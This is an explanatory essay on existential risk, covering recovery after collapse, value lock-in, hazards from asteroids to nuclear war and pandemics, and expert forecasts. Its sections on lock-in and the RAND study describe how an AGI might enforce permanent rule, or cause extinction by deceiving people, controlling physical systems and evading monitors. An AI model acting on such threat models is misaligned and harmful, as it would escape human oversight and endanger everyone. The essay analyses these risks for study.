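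If survivors did not resume farming quickly, they might have to wait a long time for a suitable climate. Warm periods come about every 100,000 years and last about 15,000. Humans have probably had similar mental abilities for the last three, but developed agriculture only in the present one, which has been unusually stable. Baum and colleagues suggest that about one warm period in three is suitable for agriculture, but they warn that three cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Greenhouse gases may extend the present warm period by tens or hundreds of thousands of years, though the extra heat could cause problems for survivors.

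The same researchers are much less confident that industry would return. They tentatively estimate that it is about as likely to stay lost as to return. Industry has developed independently only once, in Britain, and then spread. China, India, Greece and Rome had sophisticated agricultural civilisations and large trading networks without industrialising. The British case may have depended on a rare combination of cheap energy, expensive labour, scientific culture and helpful institutions. Another society would also lack the most accessible fossil fuels and metal ores, because people have already used them.

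But survivors would have some advantages that eighteenth-century Britain lacked. Much of the metal people have mined is now in cities and landfills, often as steel rather than ore. Rivers and wind could supply energy. Survivors would also know from the ruins that an industrial society was possible, although some might blame industry for the catastrophe and reject it. On balance, Baum and colleagues expect later civilisations to be smaller than ours, mainly for lack of fossil fuels, but they have little confidence in this.

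Rodriguez (2022) is more hopeful in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* She considers resources, knowledge, population, institutions and cultural values, and concludes that survivors could industrialise again, though perhaps much more slowly than the first time. She drew heavily on research and conversations with Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a handbook on rebuilding civilisation, and Haydn Belfield, who studies collapse and existential risk.

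A slow recovery would be terrible for the people waiting for it, but it would not necessarily be a permanent loss. Ten thousand years is only a hundred-thousandth of the billion that Parfit had in mind. What matters for permanence is whether the survivors industrialise before they die out. Suppose that in every 10,000 years there is a chance *r* that they industrialise and a chance *d* that they die out. If neither chance changes over time, the probability that industry eventually returns is:

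r ÷ (r + d)

If *r* is 10 per cent and *d* is 1 per cent, industry returns with a probability of about 91 per cent. If both are 1 per cent, the probability is 50 per cent. A permanent collapse therefore requires industry to be extremely hard to restart, or the survivors to be too few or too vulnerable to keep trying for long. Depleted fuels could make *r* very small, and isolation on a remote island could make *d* large. A large population spread over several continents would have a much better chance of recovering.

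Even a civilisation that recovered might fall again. If this happened repeatedly, humanity could survive for a very long time without reaching technological maturity. Bostrom argues that such a pattern needs a cause that meets three conditions:

- It must be strong enough to destroy global civilisation.
- It must be too weak to cause human extinction.
- It must return each time people rebuild to a certain level, even though circumstances differ and later societies may learn from earlier failures.

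It's hard to think of a cause that would keep meeting all three. A dangerous technology that every advanced society discovers might do so for a few cycles. But if each new civilisation has a 10 per cent chance of avoiding collapse, only about 12 per cent of such histories would still be cycling after 20 attempts. Bostrom therefore expects the cycle to end eventually, either because one civilisation avoids collapse or because humanity collapses permanently.

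### How lock-in could work

Lock-in, unlike extinction, would prevent another civilisation from replacing humanity. In the calculation where replacements are likely and equally good, extinction reduces the value of the future from 100 to 75. A worthless regime that kept both humanity and its potential replacements from doing anything better would reduce it to zero, so on these assumptions lock-in would be four times as bad as extinction.

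In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in as an event that greatly reduces a notable uncertainty about how some feature of civilisation will turn out in the long run. After it, far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability. Before *global value lock-in*, for example, powerful actors could end up with many different values. Afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it's very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it.

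Under this definition, a society can keep changing after lock-in. MacAskill, who thinks the definition is the best available, gives the example of either the United States or China becoming the dominant world power after someone builds superintelligence. The winner's system of government might change a great deal, but which country won could still affect the value of everything that followed. Lock-in can also occur while change remains possible, as when a ruling group is free to change its mind but never does. And a society might lock in good values, which would not be a catastrophe.

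Past dictators tried to make their rule last. The economist Bryan Caplan examined why totalitarian regimes ended in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died, when new leaders chose to relax their control. Caplan concluded that succession was a serious weakness, as was the existence of freer and richer countries, which showed people inside the regime what they were missing. A totalitarian world government would have no such countries outside it, and new technology might solve the problem of succession. Caplan guessed there was a 5 per cent chance that such a government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

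AI might remove the weaknesses that Caplan identified. MacAskill, drawing on *AGI and Lock-in*, imagines a dominant power that wants to enforce a constitution for ever. It could proceed as follows:

1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the means to do this, for example by making all military and police robots obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI.
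3. It stores copies in several places, so that nobody can destroy them all at once.
4. It regularly reloads the original AGI to check whether newer systems, which learn and change as they work, still have the right goals.

The fourth step differs most from human institutions. Judges today can only interpret what the American founders wrote, but MacAskill says this step would be as if they could summon the founders' ghosts and ask them. The first step assumes that the builders know how to give an AGI exactly the goals they want. If they don't, they might still lock in the future, but around goals that nobody chose.

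Rulers could also live beyond a normal human lifespan. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AGI that closely imitated him. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. He would have had no successor to reverse his policies and no colleagues with very different views. Treatments that stopped ageing would have a similar effect on succession, though they wouldn't provide loyal copies.

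Even if rulers did die, they might be able to design the next generation. MacAskill thinks most future minds will probably be artificial, and their makers will choose what those minds want. Biological parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictatorship that designed its citizens this way would need little surveillance, because they would sincerely support it. A democracy with better intentions could also preserve its errors if it made all its children share its present beliefs, since moral progress may depend partly on young people disagreeing with their elders.

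People might also alter themselves. A religious believer, for example, could make it impossible for any evidence to weaken their faith. If such people held power for a very long time, their choice would affect everyone else.

The remaining source of change is interference from outside, which one country or alliance might prevent by becoming so powerful that no rival could challenge it. Several powers might also survive but be unable to conquer one another because defence had become much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this could happen if people settle other star systems and each system is easy to defend. Whoever claimed the systems first could then keep them indefinitely. Rival countries might also agree to treaties that AGIs enforce on both sides.

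A group would not need any of these technologies when it first took power. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its position for 10 years, then uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. It works only if the government becomes more secure over time. If each stage were twice as long as the last and carried a 10 per cent chance of losing power, the government would have about a 6 per cent chance of still being in power after 27 stages, or more than a billion years. If the risk instead started at 10 per cent and halved with each stage, the government would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

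### The record of constant change

No human society has come close to this kind of stability. Empires have fallen and religions have split, and the values of most countries today would surprise people who lived there 300 years ago. MacAskill responds by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest in one slot. A long period of change could likewise end in a lasting state.

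The example shows that past change does not guarantee future change, but it doesn't show whether human history will settle down. To address that, MacAskill considers what causes change. People die and can't fully control what their successors believe. New inventions upset the balance of power, as do wars, natural disasters and rulers' mistakes. He argues that advanced AI could weaken each of these causes, and that a society at technological maturity would have no further inventions to disrupt it.

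His estimates are fairly high. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance of an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, starting within ten years at over one in three. He also expects the variance in the possible value of humanity's future to shrink by about a third this century. Others who take lock-in seriously have been more cautious about the evidence. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls lock-in a weak point of that argument and his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

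The economist Robin Hanson is more critical in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. People change their minds during their lives. Software can be copied forever, but programmers keep altering it and it gradually stops working well. He also argues that immortality does not help anyone take over the world, since many immortal beings could compete with one another.

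MacAskill's 2025 paper contains a partial answer to Hanson. A company can't bring back its founders and ask whether it still has the values they gave it, but an institution run by AGI could reload its original system and correct any drift. This answers Hanson's comparison with firms better than his point about software. Programs often fail because the world around them changes while they stay the same, and a constitution might fail for the same reason. An AGI with unchanged goals would still have to decide what those goals meant in situations its makers never imagined. It might do this well, but no institution has ever had to do it for a million years.

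Hanson adds that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so nothing would last forever. This is a fair objection to the word "forever", but Earth is likely to remain habitable for only about that long, so it would make little practical difference to anyone concerned with humanity's future here.

### Competition without a winner

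One reader of MacAskill's summary asked what would happen if several immortal beings or AI institutions had conflicting values. They might fight indefinitely, and natural selection might then decide the outcome. MacAskill would presumably answer that treaties or strong defences could end the contest. If neither did, humanity might lose control of its future even though nobody had seized control.

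In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an *evolutionary future*, in which competition leads to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. He uses agriculture as a historical example. Early farmers were worse nourished and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land. Farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory, so hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Nobody could choose between the two ways of life for humanity as a whole.

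Competition could also change what decision-makers want. Digital minds that worked harder or copied themselves more readily might become more common, while those with other interests gradually disappeared. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, consciousness might vanish because it didn't help anyone compete economically. Even if people later found a way to stop competing, competition would already have determined what they valued.

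Assadi argues that something would have to stop this process, and considers three possibilities. A world government could ban practices that are harmful but give an advantage to those who adopt them. Without a world government, countries might coordinate closely enough to do the same. If they couldn't, strong defences might let each community live as it liked without fear of conquest. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least:

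P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi does not recommend particular numbers. If each of the three factors is 50 per cent, the result is 12.5 per cent. For a result of 1 per cent with equal factors, each safeguard would have to be nearly 80 per cent likely to appear when the earlier ones had failed.

Most people today live well above subsistence, and many countries keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi's example is strict limits on nuclear power. Both observations may suggest that competition is weaker than his argument requires. He replies that modern conditions may be temporary. Economic growth must eventually slow if resources are limited, and population growth could then bring people back to subsistence. Rapid technological change also prevents any one way of life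 from winning completely. If technology stopped advancing, the most competitive practices would have time to spread everywhere and might then remain dominant indefinitely.

Technological maturity could therefore fix the future's course in two different ways. It could help a ruling group preserve its chosen values, or give competition enough time to eliminate all but the most successful values. Hanson accuses MacAskill of confusing the two. Both could meet Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, since either would greatly narrow the range of likely outcomes.

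But they call for opposite precautions. A strong world authority could restrain competition, but it would also be best able to impose its own values permanently. MacAskill recognises this problem in *What We Owe the Future*, where he says people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger of this remedy. Competition may make values converge in the long run, but Hanson expects them to converge much faster if central bodies can regulate it.

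Assadi also warns that efforts to stop an evolutionary future may fail or create serious new risks. He claims only that such a future could plausibly be an existential catastrophe, not that it must be bad. Agriculture was bad for many early farmers, but few of their descendants would say it destroyed humanity's potential.

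## Which hazards could cause a permanent loss

Most disasters that people fear would leave survivors. To cause human extinction, a hazard must kill nearly everyone in every place where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. A permanent collapse of civilisation would take less than that.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes that need separate evidence. This advice about AI applies to every hazard. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain how a disaster would begin and spread, and why intervention and adaptation would fail everywhere, even in remote communities.

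### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

An asteroid about ten kilometres across struck what is now Mexico 66 million years ago and probably killed off the dinosaurs. A large impact kills mostly far from the crater, by throwing up enough dust and sulphur compounds to dim the sunlight, so that plants stop growing and animals starve. People can store food and plan ahead, but scholars disagree about whether that would prevent extinction. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of research on each hazard, reports that Ord thinks another impact of this size would threaten extinction, while others expect some populations to survive.

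Impacts large enough to disrupt photosynthesis worldwide are very rare. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites an estimate of one about every 15 million years. Asteroids about a kilometre across hit roughly every 500,000 years, but these may not cause even a global catastrophe. Astronomers have worked out the paths of 95 per cent of the asteroids larger than this, and Ord puts the chance that one hits the Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000.

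A very large volcanic eruption could also dim the sun and ruin harvests. The worst of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago. Some researchers used to think it almost wiped humans out, but archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time. Volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could kill everyone.

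The most destructive volcanic events have been flood basalts, enormous lava flows that continue for hundreds of thousands of years. They probably played a large part in three of the five biggest mass extinctions, but they occur only once every 20 to 30 million years.

After an impact or a single eruption, the sky would clear within years, so the long-term loss would depend on how many people survived and whether they could rebuild. Researchers know less about survival and rebuilding than about the asteroids themselves. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, as saying it is uncertain whether an impact would bring down civilisation. Baum suggests treating any asteroid more than 100 metres across as a possible cause of global catastrophe.

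### An upper limit on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate the total risk from natural hazards using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If natural hazards had been very dangerous, we would probably not be here. This method includes hazards that nobody has discovered, which adding up the known ones would leave out.

Suppose the chance of extinction is the same every year, and call it μ. The probability of surviving for *t* years is then:

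P(survival) = e^(−μt)

For a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the probability of surviving 200,000 years is:

e^(−200,000 ÷ 14,000) = e^(−14.3) ≈ 0.0000006

That is roughly one in a million. For a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 it is:

e^(−200,000 ÷ 87,000) = e^(−2.3) ≈ 0.1

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Humanity's survival so far would be extremely unlikely at the first rate and somewhat unlikely at the second. If the survival record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the second limit falls to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the three limits are about 1 in 140, 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700.

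These are upper limits, so the real risk may be much smaller. They reflect how surprising our survival would be at a given level of risk, which is different from the probability that the risk is at that level. Calculating that probability would also require an estimate of the risk made before looking at the record.

### The survivorship objection

Humanity's long survival might reflect only luck, not a low risk of extinction, because an extinct species cannot study its own history. If humans needed a very long time to develop science, then anyone able to date a fossil would find a long history of survival, however dangerous the world had been.

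Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that lucky survivors of a very dangerous world would usually have a short history. Suppose a human-like species takes a million years on average to develop science but typically lasts only 1,000. Nearly all such species die out first, and the few that succeed must do so exceptionally quickly, after about 1,000 years. A species that has survived for 200,000 years can still conclude that its world is less dangerous than the one in this example.

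The simplest model treats the development of science as a single chance event, equally likely in any year. No matter how long science usually takes to develop, the strict limit weakens only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and the looser one from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

The objection works much better if science requires a nearly fixed time, say 195,000 years of gradual progress that no luck can shorten. Any scientists would then look back on a long record of survival, however high the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, because it implies that a species is even less likely to discover science early than to survive 200,000 very dangerous years. They note that people in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This only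 suggests that science could also have come early, since art is not science.

Other species provide a better check, since their fate hardly affects whether we exist to study them. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Even a high estimate for mammals gives a typical species a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 560,000. The fossil record contains only 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. One estimate has eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happening every 17,000 years, but people have lived through eruptions of this kind, so that rate overstates the risk of extinction from them.

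### What the limit leaves out

The calculation applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 0.04 per cent of the past 200,000 years, so humanity's survival during the rest of that time is not evidence about the risk they pose. The same is true of engineered viruses and advanced AI.

New technology can also make natural hazards worse. Air travel spreads diseases that might once have died out in one valley, and a country might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate. But the limit still helps in judging claims about these risks. Anyone who claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk at least 14 times.

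Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. As an illustration, they use President Kennedy's estimate of the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. If the chance of war was one in three, and one in a thousand such wars would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times their strict limit for natural extinction risk. However, the one-in-a-thousand figure is only an assumption, and the result depends on it.

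The limit also applies only to extinction, because for nearly all of the 200,000 years there was no civilisation to lose. By the same formula, a civilisation with a 1 in 2,200 yearly risk of collapse would still have a one in ten chance of lasting 5,000 years. History is therefore weak evidence against a 4 per cent risk of worldwide collapse per century, even from natural causes.

RAND, an American research organisation that works on national security, has compared six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, abrupt climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. A RAND newsletter reports that the overall risk of global catastrophe has risen in recent years and will probably keep rising over the next decade. The researchers do not expect supervolcanoes, asteroids or comets to contribute to the increase.

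### Nuclear war

The blasts and radiation of a nuclear war would kill people in and around the targets. The greater danger to everyone else is *nuclear winter*, in which smoke from burning cities and oilfields rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years. Crops fail, causing famine even in countries that took no part in the war.

Scientists disagree about how much smoke a nuclear war would produce. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report one team's estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and one between Russia and the United States more than five billion. Another team's model produces less soot and a milder winter. The world had about 12,500 warheads in 2023, down from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s, but tension between nuclear powers has grown and important treaties have lapsed.

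Even if a nuclear war killed five billion people, around three billion would survive, far more than Rodriguez thinks humanity needs to avoid extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins therefore consider direct extinction unlikely. Nuclear war could more plausibly cause an existential catastrophe through a collapse after which the survivors never restore industry, or through the kind of government that emerges afterwards.

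### Climate change

Climate change kills through heat, drought, flooding, hunger and disease. It develops more slowly than nuclear winter, so people would have time to cut emissions, change their crops or move. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would likely warm the Earth by 2.5 to 4°C. That would cause terrible damage, but much of the Earth would remain habitable.

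Extinction would require far more warming than this. In one model, certain low clouds break up when carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 parts per million, about three times the present level, adding another 8°C. The researchers stress how uncertain the model is. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman suggested a 1 per cent chance of 20°C of warming, which would make most of the planet too hot for people. He offered this only as a rough figure, and later work has made it look less likely that the climate is very highly sensitive to carbon dioxide.

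Ord and MacAskill both conclude that the direct risk of extinction from warming is very low. Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that scientists have neglected the worst cases and that warming could make other dangers worse, though they don't claim that the direct risk is high. On present evidence the stronger concern is the one Greaves mentions, a permanent fall in the number of people the Earth can support.

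### Natural and engineered pandemics

Infectious disease contributed to 3.7 per cent of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population. By one estimate, epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population, but even those left survivors.

To cause extinction, a natural disease would have to reach practically everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them. Some communities are remote, others would isolate themselves, and people differ in their resistance. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction, though it might contribute.

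Engineered diseases may not have the limits of natural ones. International law bans biological weapons, but leading states ran large programmes in the past, and advances in biology are making dangerous work cheaper and easier. Few people want to kill everyone, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had an almost apocalyptic ideology, tried to make an anthrax weapon. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in known life. They feared that these bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If so, isolation would protect survivors much less than it does from a human disease.

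Specialists' estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics differ widely. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called the likelihood of full extinction extremely low, though they didn't rule it out. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 30 over a century, which the philosopher David Thorstad criticises as too high. The estimates may differ partly because Ord's also includes pandemics that could permanently destroy civilisation without killing everyone. Other researchers have described how such a collapse might begin, with so many people ill or afraid to work that food, water, power and policing break down.

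### Artificial intelligence and the RAND study

AI could contribute to catastrophe if people use it to fight more destructive wars, or if it advances dangerous science faster than governments can respond. Humans might also lose control of AGI that can plan better than they can, which is the possibility most directly connected with extinction. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* recounts.

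In May 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician were all sceptical. They tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered.

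They examined three familiar dangers that an AI might exploit, but did not consider whether an AI would try to do so. They counted an attempt as a success only if it killed every human.

They concluded that nuclear war was very unlikely to cause extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Some people would survive and might rebuild.

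The team judged pathogens a plausible threat. Killing 99.99 per cent of people would not be enough, because a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality, and that AI could help spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, because the AI would have to find another way to reach them.

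The team found that faster warming from carbon dioxide would not be enough to cause a permanent loss, since people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make much more powerful greenhouse gases, some of which last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise this production without international monitors stopping it.

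Vermeer says that none of these extinctions could happen by accident. The AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating after the humans who maintained it had gone

The need for intent offers only limited reassurance. Vermeer accepts that developers could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. An AI might also kill everyone in pursuit of something else, as the machine does in Bostrom's example. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe an AI that alters the environment on a huge scale and is indifferent to whether people survive. RAND's conclusion about intent is strongest for pathogens and nuclear weapons, where somebody would have to hunt down the last isolated groups, and weaker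 for changes that would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that RAND's study overlooks what an AI could do after taking control. Past genocides show how easily those in power can kill a population with simple technology, and an AI that nobody could remove would have as long as it liked to find the survivors. This is a good reply to the argument that humans are too scattered to all be killed, but it assumes that the AI has already taken control. The main question would then be whether an AI could take lasting control, which is a different question from RAND's.

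A permanent AI takeover, like any lasting tyranny, could also deprive humanity of its future while leaving billions of people alive and cities intact. An asteroid could do so only by killing people or destroying what they have built.

Many experts doubt that an AI could get that far. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, says that biological design depends on so many conditions being right that an attempt would more likely fail. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, replies that a much more capable AI could trick people into doing the practical work. Vermeer's list of requirements suggests why both points matter, since an AI would have to overcome physical obstacles and might use people to do it.

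### Hazards in combination

Several of these dangers together might cause an existential catastrophe even if none could alone. When the asteroid struck 66 million years ago, volcanic eruptions in India had already put life under stress. Similarly, a world recovering from nuclear war might be unable to contain a pandemic or divert an asteroid. Modern cities depend on long supply chains, so a power or transport failure could quickly make them unlivable.

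The probability of several disasters happening together is hard to estimate, because multiplying their separate probabilities is correct only if one disaster does not make another more likely. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins regard total extinction as "a very high bar", even for several disasters at once. The case for permanent collapse is easier to make, because each new disaster would interrupt rebuilding and leave fewer people to start again.

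### What experts and forecasters have estimated

In *The precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. Misaligned AI accounted for most of this, at one in ten. People sometimes quote that figure as a probability of extinction, but it also includes outcomes that humans survive. Specialists surveyed in 2008 about extinction itself put the chance at 19 per cent by 2100.

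From June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together specialists in the various risks and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They estimated the chance of a *catastrophe*, defined as the death of more than 10 per cent of humans within five years, and the chance of extinction. "Extinction" included any fall in the population below 5,000, although Rodriguez's work suggests that a group of that size might recover.

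According to Longterm Wiki, the specialists' median forecast was a 20 per cent overall chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9 per cent and 1 per cent. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the specialists' median was 12 per cent and the superforecasters' was 2.1 per cent. Superforecasters gave asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes apart from disease only 0.05 per cent. Both groups considered AI much more dangerous than these natural causes.

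The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project that has run them since 2016. It asks researchers how likely it is that future AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10 per cent and the mean had risen to 18.3 per cent, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

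The table sets these beside a 2025 panel of 272 experts, which answered a much broader question about harm from AI.

| Who, and when they answered | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk specialists, 2008 | Extinction from any cause | 2100 | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any cause | Next 100 years | About 1 in 6 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | Next 100 years | About 1 in 10 |
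| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics | Next 100 years | About 1 in 30 |
| Tournament, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years, any cause | 2100 | Specialists 20%, superforecasters 9% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Same, caused by AI | 2100 | Specialists 12%, superforecasters 2.1% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction from any cause (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2100 | Specialists 6%, superforecasters 1% |
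| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Same | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Panel of 272 experts, late 2025 | More than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar damage to society, for each of 24 AI risks | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 |

The last row shows how the word "catastrophe" can mislead. Under the panel's definition, given in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the Covid-19 pandemic would count as a catastrophe several times over. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report on the panel, the experts' most common concerns about harm by 2030 are weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and disinformation. These are serious, but we can infer little about the chance of a permanent loss from a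 high chance of such harm.

Some researchers give higher figures for narrower claims. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. This is a much bolder claim than the similar-sounding AI Impacts median, because it excludes disempowerment and allows only ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, agreed that 10 per cent was not unreasonable. The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as adding that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

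### Why these are judgements, and why they differ

Estimates of asteroid risk are based on craters and measured orbits. Nobody can measure the frequency of AI takeovers or engineered extinctions in this way. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins say such risks are hard to estimate because some of the events are extremely rare, others have no precedent, and many involve several interacting causes. Even for asteroids, the chance that the last survivors would starve is a matter of judgement. Ord said his own figures were meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

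Forecasters usually learn from their mistakes, but nobody could score a forecast after extinction. Surviving the century would not show whether the risk had been 1 per cent or 15. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains that predictions of doom lack the falsifiability that science requires. Her criticism of the precise-looking figures is fair, though low estimates are just as hard to test as high ones.

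The survey results also depend on who replies. AI Impacts sent its latest questionnaire to nearly 20,000 addresses and received answers from about 10 per cent. It recruited researchers who had published at leading conferences and in a leading journal, so it probably reached too few people at the main AI companies, which now publish less. Those who replied disagreed widely. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them answered 1 per cent or less and another quarter answered 25 per cent or more. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average answer to a similar question was 50.5 per cent before the discussion began, presumably because worried people were more likely to attend.

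Language models give far more similar answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 models' answers to the AI Impacts question. The median was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of the answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. These answers add little to the evidence, because the models learned from much of the same human writing and so are not independent.

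The split between specialists and superforecasters is harder to explain. People who already think a risk is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it, which would raise the specialists' estimates, but specialists may also understand mechanisms that a generalist misses. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that are settled within a few years, where it is usually right to assume that little will change. The tournament's results can't show whether that habit is a poor guide to a technology without precedent or a sensible defence against alarming stories.

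Participants had incentives to persuade one another, yet few changed their minds. The lower estimates tended to come from people who were better at predicting other participants' answers. This is some evidence of good judgement, but predicting those answers is very different from predicting extinction. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, bringing together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it to find out what divided them. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes this effort. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, so the two groups disagreed partly about how to judge an unfamiliar future.

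People who agree about the technology can also give different probabilities because they expect different responses to it. One reader of Hanania's article suggests that some optimists assume governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. Two people might think unrestricted AI would be equally dangerous, but the one who expects government limits might answer 2 per cent and the one who doesn't might answer 20.

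## Whether permanent losses deserve a priority of their own

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1 per cent. Some philosophers think that even a risk this low would put existential catastrophe ahead of almost every other problem, because so much is at stake. Their argument has four premises:

1. Humanity's future could be very large and very good.
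2. An existential catastrophe would permanently remove most of it.
3. People can lower the probability of such a catastrophe.
4. Few other things people can do have effects that last as long.

If these are all true, a very small reduction in risk is worth a great deal. Suppose a project lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives on Earth, the project saves an average of:

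10^16 ÷ 10^9 = 10^7 lives

That is ten million lives. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the same project saves an average of eight.

### Bostrom's rule and the limits of trial and error

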